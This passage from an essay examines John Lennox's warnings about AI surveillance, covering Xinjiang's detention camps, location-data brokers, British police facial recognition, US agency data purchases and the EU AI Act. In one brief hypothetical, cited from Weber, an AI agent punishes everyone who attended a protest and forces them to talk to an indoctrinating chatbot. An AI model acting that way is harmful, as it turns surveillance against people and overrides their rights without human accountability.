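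A second leak gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The researchers partly verified it by finding two of its identity numbers on the social credit system's court blacklist. The surveillance system flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for links to sensitive countries after she received four calls from a foreign number. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Another detainee had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 percent of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or planning violence.

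These documents support Lennox's claim that surveillance sends people to the camps, but officials also had quotas to meet. One official told Human Rights Watch that after the quotas arrived, "we began to arrest people randomly". He said they arrested drunkards and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. He also said colleagues could not keep up with the system's checks and later got through them by asking leading questions, such as whether a missing villager had just been working in the fields.

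### The camps and the prisons

The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), interviewed former detainees, most of whom had spent two to 18 months in the camps. None were free to leave or saw a lawyer, and about half had no contact with their families. OHCHR found patterns of torture or other ill-treatment between 2017 and 2019, and judged allegations of rape credible. It concluded that the abuses in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

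The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and says that people could join or leave freely and that it closed them in 2019. It called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" (Inkyfada, *China Cables*, 2019) and accused the UN office of smearing China (WorldECR, 2022). It justifies its security campaign as a response to terrorism, and there had been deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. But the government wrote in its own white paper that courts or security officials decided who went, which undermines its claim that attendance was voluntary.

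Nobody outside the Chinese government has been able to count the detainees, so estimates of the camp population are extrapolated from leaked local figures and interviews. The usual estimate is about one million. LiCAS News' *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* gives up to 1.8 million, but this includes everyone held since early 2017, and the article doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Lennox's figure of 1.5 million falls between the two. The date he gives is harder to defend, because at least some of the camps appear to have closed, and by 2021 many detainees were probably in prison instead.

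Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison* (2026) describes these prison sentences as a second track that began alongside the camps in 2017, with rushed trials and often copied evidence. The figures for this track are firmer. Official data cited in the Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) show that Xinjiang's authorities prosecuted over 578,000 people from 2017 to 2022, including ordinary criminals and people who are not Uyghur. Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025) covered a report estimating that probably over half a million people from Turkic minorities were in prison or internment. The report also found that the authorities were using pretrial jails more as the camps closed. In Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Chinese cop details Uyghur forced labour, repression in Xinjiang*, an exile group relayed a similar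 account from a former police officer named Zhang, who estimated that more than half the detainees in one jurisdiction received long prison sentences.

In August 2026, Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reported that mass surveillance, arbitrary detention and restrictions on travel were continuing. It also cited an estimate that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, which supports what Lennox says about divided families.

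### How well Orwell fits

Orwell's vision fits best inside the camps, where the authorities tried to change what people believed. *The robots are watching us* (Wang, 2020) describes how police put Yueming Zhou in a camp for five months after she used a virtual private network to sign up for classes at her university while visiting Xinjiang from abroad. She already spoke fluent Mandarin, but had to "learn" it there, sing the national anthem and memorise patriotic slogans. Another former detainee told Campbell that he had to sit still on a plastic stool for 17 hours at a stretch while four cameras recorded him. After his release, officials made him write a daily self-criticism.

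Winston Smith's interrogator wants him to believe what the Party says. It is harder to tell whether the camp authorities wanted sincere belief. Guards told one of the people OHCHR interviewed to assure a foreign delegation that inmates went home every night, so perhaps obedience was enough. The torture findings make a place like the Black Room quite credible, but the brutality Lennox describes is more ordinary than that of Orwell's Room 101, which uses each prisoner's own worst fear.

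Outside the camps, Xinjiang resembles Orwell's novel less closely. Orwell's Party watches its own members closely and mostly ignores the proles, while the police in Xinjiang single out Muslims, ordering them off buses for identity checks as Han passengers stay seated. Orwell also imagined people monitoring the screens, whereas a computer can apply a rule about petrol or electricity without anyone watching.

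People still do most of the follow-up work. *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) is an interview with the political scientist Minxin Pei, who estimates that China has up to 15 million informants. Pei thinks they matter more than the technology, because a hat or mask can defeat a facial recognition camera, but nobody knows which colleague is informing. This reliance on informants brings China closer to Orwell, whose Thought Police use informers too, including children who denounce their parents. Lennox's emphasis on cameras makes the two look less alike.

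Xinjiang also counts against the idea that seduction leads to oppression. People there chose to buy the phones that the police used against them, but the police got most of their data by force or legal compulsion, through checkpoints, home visits, phone searches and mandatory registration.

### Newer AI in Chinese policing

Pei's view may be going out of date. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, agrees that the system has depended on people, but argues that AI is taking over more of their work. China now has about 700 million cameras. With language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, police can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for details such as a person in a green hoodie. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city management system in which one AI agent directs others and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Wuyishan and Yichang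 were the first two cities chosen for it. That month, police in Hangzhou presented a humanoid robot that is part of a network of drones and driverless cars.

Robots are allowed to point out suspicious behaviour but not yet to arrest anyone, and the police still describe their machines as assistants. The most frightening passages in Weber are hypothetical. In one, an AI agent punishes everyone who attended a protest and makes them talk to a chatbot that indoctrinates them. Even so, better software could remove a limit on the IJOP. Exhausted officials faked its checks because there were too many. A language model that can question people and compare their answers with other records would not get tired. It is not clear whether Xinjiang's police use one this way.

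More data does not necessarily give the authorities much foresight. In November 2022, after ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, thousands of people in Shanghai and other cities protested against Covid lockdowns. In 2024, officials monitored students' mass night-time bicycle rides in Henan for weeks but were still shocked by the size of the crowds. Pei says the system monitors known threats but cannot predict unknown ones.

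### What Lennox gets right about Xinjiang

Lennox is right about what matters most: mass detention, torture, broken families and an attempt to remake people's beliefs. He is less reliable about the technology. The authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, but Human Rights Watch found that they keep this information in central databases, which they can link to a person's identity number. The identity card therefore does not need to hold any DNA. The "reliability status" does exist in practice. When Yueming Zhou swiped her card on the way to see a film, it set off an alarm and the police came. An officer told another former detainee that the police updated the list every day.

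The claim that the authorities record every movement and conversation is exaggerated. The IJOP lost track of phones, cars and people often enough that officers had a special form for finding them. In Ms. T's case it had the number and length of her calls, not a recording of what the sisters said. But people who cannot know what the police are recording have to assume the worst. Gulnur Kosdaulet travelled to Xinjiang four times to look for her husband, whom police had detained after finding WhatsApp on his phone. She told Campbell that even friends in the Communist Party were afraid to let a camera catch them talking to her.

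## Privacy and liberty in democratic states

Lennox thinks Western countries could do to their own citizens what China does to the Uyghurs. He usually begins the argument with the smartphone he willingly carries. In Mind Matters' *2084 vs 1984*, taken from a 2020 podcast, he said the phone gathers information about where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, and that companies sell this information to third parties without permission. The police want facial recognition to pick a terrorist out of a football crowd, and the public is told that giving up privacy will bring security. In a 2023 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Lennox said he did not know whether people would get the promised security.

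Lennox told Mind Matters in 2020 that the West already has all the equipment for a totalitarian surveillance state: "The only difference is that it is not (yet) under centralised state control." Two years later he told John Anderson, a former deputy prime minister of Australia, that people were "sleepwalking" into such a state and would wake up when the central authority had too much control for them to escape (The Singju Post has the transcript).

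### The source of "not yet"

Lennox credits this claim to someone else, but his descriptions of the source vary. In Mind Matters' *John Lennox Answers Our Questions About AI in 2084* (2020), he said only that "the point has been made". In 2022 he told the C.S. Lewis Institute that it came from a Chinese author's article in "Time or Newsweek" a couple of years earlier. In a December 2023 lecture, he called it "a famous article".

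Campbell's 2019 report for TIME, the obvious candidate for the source of Lennox's "only difference" claim, does not contain it. The closest passage is a comment by Lokman Tsui, a privacy expert in Hong Kong, who said that business models everywhere encourage people to share data and that China shows what happens when the state goes after it. Campbell also wrote that Western democracies were enacting safeguards, which counts against Lennox's claim. *Data Leviathan*, a 2019 essay in The New York Review of Books by Kenneth Roth and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, is another possible source. It doesn't make the claim either, though it warns that privacy law often lags behind technology even in countries with better legal protection than China.

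Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) had already noted that technology similar to China's was available in the West. Lennox may have combined several things he had read. The claim could still be true, but its attribution to an unidentified Chinese expert should not give it authority.

### How a phone's location reaches a government

Lennox's favourite commercial example is Amazon recommending a second book. Amazon can do this from its own records, so the example does not show anyone selling data. The trade in location data is better evidence of such sales.

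A free weather app with permission to use someone's location can share it with other companies in at least two ways. The developer may have included software from a data company, which pays for a copy of the coordinates. When the app has space for an advert, it can also send an ad exchange the phone's advertising identifier and details such as its model and location. The exchange passes these to many potential advertisers, who bid for the space. The losing bidders see the details too, and some companies have kept them.

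Data brokers buy records from many apps and link them using each phone's advertising identifier. The identifier doesn't contain a name, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday is easy to connect to a person. Brokers then sell the records to retailers, investors and government agencies.

In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, had been sending users' locations to the broker X-Mode, which sold data to US military contractors. The app needs a location to calculate prayer times and the direction of Mecca. Muslim Pro ended the arrangement after the report. The case supports Lennox's claim that data given up for convenience can reach the state, although the report did not show that the military had used these records against anyone.

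Advisers to the US director of national intelligence made much the same argument as Lennox in a report that the government released in 2023. They wrote that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that people now carried them in the form of smartphones, without the government's involvement.

Lennox has weaker evidence for his suspicion that phones are listening. He told his 2023 interviewer, Samuel Marusca, about a robot vacuum cleaner that photographed its owner's sitting room, after which she saw adverts for matching curtains, but he gave no source. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University tested more than 17,000 Android apps and found none secretly recording sound, though a few sent out pictures or video of the screen. Companies can usually learn enough from people's searches, purchases and locations to target adverts.

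### Zuboff's objection to Big Brother

Lennox takes the term "surveillance capitalism" from Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that companies such as Google collect far more data on people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to advertisers. Lennox describes this as selling people's data, but the largest companies mostly keep the data and sell advertisers the chance to reach the right person at the right moment.

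A company can make its predictions more accurate by influencing the behaviour it predicts. Zuboff's best-known example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around looking for cartoon creatures. Businesses paid to become locations in the game, which brought players to their premises.

Zuboff thinks Big Brother is the wrong comparison for corporate surveillance. Orwell's Party wanted to change what Winston Smith believed, whereas a company doesn't care what its users believe as long as it can observe and shape what they do. She calls this power "instrumentarian." Lennox cites Zuboff and Orwell together without addressing her objection. Huxley's World State fits her account better, but it needed contented citizens, and a company can make money from angry users.

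Her objection does not make the data safe, however, because a company that does not care what its users believe may not care who buys its records either, and the buyer may care about those beliefs. The writer Cory Doctorow argues that Zuboff too readily believes technology companies' boasts to advertisers about how well they can influence people. If he is right, these companies are better at watching people than at controlling them.

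### Police cameras in Britain

British police were already using live facial recognition, which checks passers-by in real time, when Lennox said in 2022 that he had read they "would like to have" this kind of technology. South Wales Police began using it in 2017, and Campbell reported that London police made their first arrest with facial recognition in 2018. Lennox was more accurate when he warned Bible Gateway of an "increasing danger" that the West would use the technology for intrusive surveillance.

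In a typical British deployment, officers park a van with cameras on a busy street. The software compares each face with a watchlist of faces that the police have chosen for that operation. If it reports a match, an officer looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the facial data of people who do not match.

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reported that its cameras scanned about 3.15 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The police made 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,300 faces scanned. There were far fewer errors than critics of the early systems would have expected, but eight of the ten people wrongly matched were Black. The force said the number was too small to show bias. Even a rare error can be serious for the person matched. In February 2024, officers near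 London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who worked to prevent knife crime, after a false match. They kept him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints.

British courts have placed some limits on police use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully against Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex. The court did not ban the technology, and the police resumed using it under revised policies.

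In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, opened a consultation on a dedicated law for police facial recognition. Until then, the police had relied on their general powers, along with data protection, equality and human rights law. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. This timing gives some support to Lennox's complaint that ethics lags behind technology.

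### One terrorist in a football crowd

Lennox's example of a terrorist at a football match can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose 60,000 people pass the cameras, and one of them is a terrorist whose face is on the watchlist. Let *N* be the number of people, *f* the chance that the system wrongly flags an innocent person, and *d* the chance that it recognises the terrorist. Then:

false alerts per true match ≈ (*N* × *f*) / *d*

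The Metropolitan Police's figures give *f* = 10 / 3,150,000, or about 1 in 315,000. A reasonable figure for *d* is 0.89, the detection rate that Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured in 2023 when it tested police software. The system would therefore produce about 0.19 false alerts per stadium match. If Lennox's terrorist is in the stadium, the technology does well, with about 0.21 false alerts for every correct identification.

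But the police do not know that, and hardly any football crowd contains a wanted terrorist. If one attends one match in a thousand, the cameras will produce on average about 190 false alerts and 0.89 true ones over a thousand matches, or about 214 false alerts for each true one. The police will have scanned 60 million faces in the process.

The result also depends heavily on the settings. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces and a less strict match threshold, the laboratory found a false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000. A crowd of 60,000 would then produce ten false alerts, or on average about 11 for every true match, even with the terrorist present. South Wales Police did slightly worse at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, where their system made 2,297 wrong matches and 173 correct ones.

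Better software can reduce these errors, but it cannot recognise an attacker who is not on the watchlist. It also makes Lennox's political worry more serious, because a more accurate system is more useful to a government that wants to find protesters.

### What American agencies use and buy

Americans' data used to be used mainly for commercial purposes. *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, said that hundreds of companies collected the data for profit and that the state also used it but was not "the primary user".

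Government interest in AI surveillance has since grown. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) cites a report that the Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring. The people it watches include journalists, legal observers, dissidents and protesters as well as immigrants. Immigration officers can use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone in the street and search government databases for a match. Unlike the British vans, the app doesn't need a watchlist prepared for a particular operation.

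Agencies have also bought location data, which can let them avoid seeking a warrant. American law has long held that people lose some of their right to privacy in information they share with a company. Roth and Wang point out in The New York Review of Books that this makes little sense when nobody can use a phone without sharing such information. In 2018 the Supreme Court narrowed the rule, deciding that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the decision does not cover data that anyone can buy.

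In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules when using purchased location data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it. These purchases are the best American evidence for Lennox's thesis, because people gave up the data for convenience and the police could get it without court approval.

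### Is central control the only difference?

Lennox is right that the equipment is similar, and some of it has the same origins. Barboza (2022), in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance State*, interviewed two Wall Street Journal reporters who traced the building blocks of China's system to the West. Human Rights Watch (2023) added that accounts of Chinese surveillance often leave out the influence of Western policing doctrines. Chinese companies have in turn marketed surveillance systems to more than 80 countries, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*.

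The purposes differ, however. In POGO's *The Continuous Action Special*, Wang said that China's surveillance has an explicit political goal, "social stability", which means keeping the Communist Party in power. She also noted that facial recognition faces strong opposition in democracies. In May 2019, for instance, San Francisco became the first major American city to stop its police from using it. China has no independent courts in which someone like Bridges could win, and its citizens cannot vote the government out.

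The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States with its AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025. The Act prohibits scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. This would probably rule out the harsher parts of a points scheme like Meritown's, but it would not stop a court from penalising a debtor under an ordinary law.

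The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three main exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass its own law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The exceptions would cover the terrorist in Lennox's example but not routine scanning of every football crowd.

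These limits have gaps. The Act does not cover national security, and it has looser rules for facial recognition on recorded video. In March 2025 Hungary, an EU member, banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Critics said this broke EU law. The police did not need new technology to threaten marchers, because a parliamentary majority only had to change the list of offences. A huge crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway.

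The most important differences are independent courts, elections and laws that people can enforce, but Lennox mentions only central control. His "yet" is harder to dismiss, because a government can weaken all of these protections while keeping the cameras. It can also centralise information it already has. In March 2025, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. That is still a long way from the surveillance in Xinjiang, but it moves in the direction Lennox fears.

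### What Lennox proposes

Lennox wants ethics to keep up with technology, although he told Mind Matters in 2020 that he saw "little hope" of this. Three years later he told Marusca he was surprised that Britain was taking regulation less seriously than some other countries. He thinks ordinary users have almost no influence beyond refusing to buy a smartphone, so he looks to people inside the industry. He wants Christians to work in AI research and help decide its direction. His model is Rosalind Picard, a Christian scientist at MIT who developed a smartwatch that warns of seizures. The watch is a useful example of very close monitoring that benefits the person being monitored.

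Lennox has less faith in written principles. He approves of the Asilomar principles, a set of voluntary guidelines that AI researchers drew up in 2017, but says that having rules on the wall is different from getting them "into the hearts" of executives. He points out that Hitler signed treaties and broke them once he had power. Lennox also argues that an ethics based on everyone's interests works only among equals. In his example, twenty equally strong children will insist on sharing ice cream fairly, but a dictator can refuse to share and ask what anyone will do about it.

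This is a good argument for dividing power, though Lennox does not use it that way. Bridges was helped by a court that could overrule the police, not by voluntary principles. A secular reader can accept Lennox's doubts about written promises and conclude that the remedy is judges, legislators and regulators who can enforce them.

Lennox bases his own answer on his belief that human beings have infinite value because God made them in his image. He also believes that morality has no rational basis without God. He accepts that atheists can behave well, but thinks they are relying on a moral sense that God gave them. Many philosophers would reject these claims, and people can oppose mass surveillance without settling the matter. Human rights law already requires government monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and people of different beliefs can support that rule for different reasons.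 Belief in the image of God has not reliably restrained rulers, since Christian states have persecuted dissenters, including other Christians.

If people have worth that does not depend on their usefulness, a government cannot justify treating an innocent minority as suspects just because the majority feels safer. Someone weighing costs and benefits can miss this. A secular reader can accept the conclusion without Lennox's theology.

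Lennox's fear for Christians comes from the same theology. Christian Today's *John Lennox warns of dangers of AI in the wrong hands* reports that he warned AI could help create a totalitarian society and said Christians need to be informed about it. OCCA's *Can we live with AI?* summarises a 2024 conference where he again compared Tegmark's security bracelet with the mark in Revelation 13. Believers who refused the mark would be the first victims of such a system.

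A reader who does not accept the prophecy can still take the danger to believers seriously, because Xinjiang's police already flag people for donating to a mosque or preaching the Quran without permission. A hostile government could use the same methods against a church. In the West, companies can trade data on believers without any central authority ordering it, as the Muslim Pro case showed.
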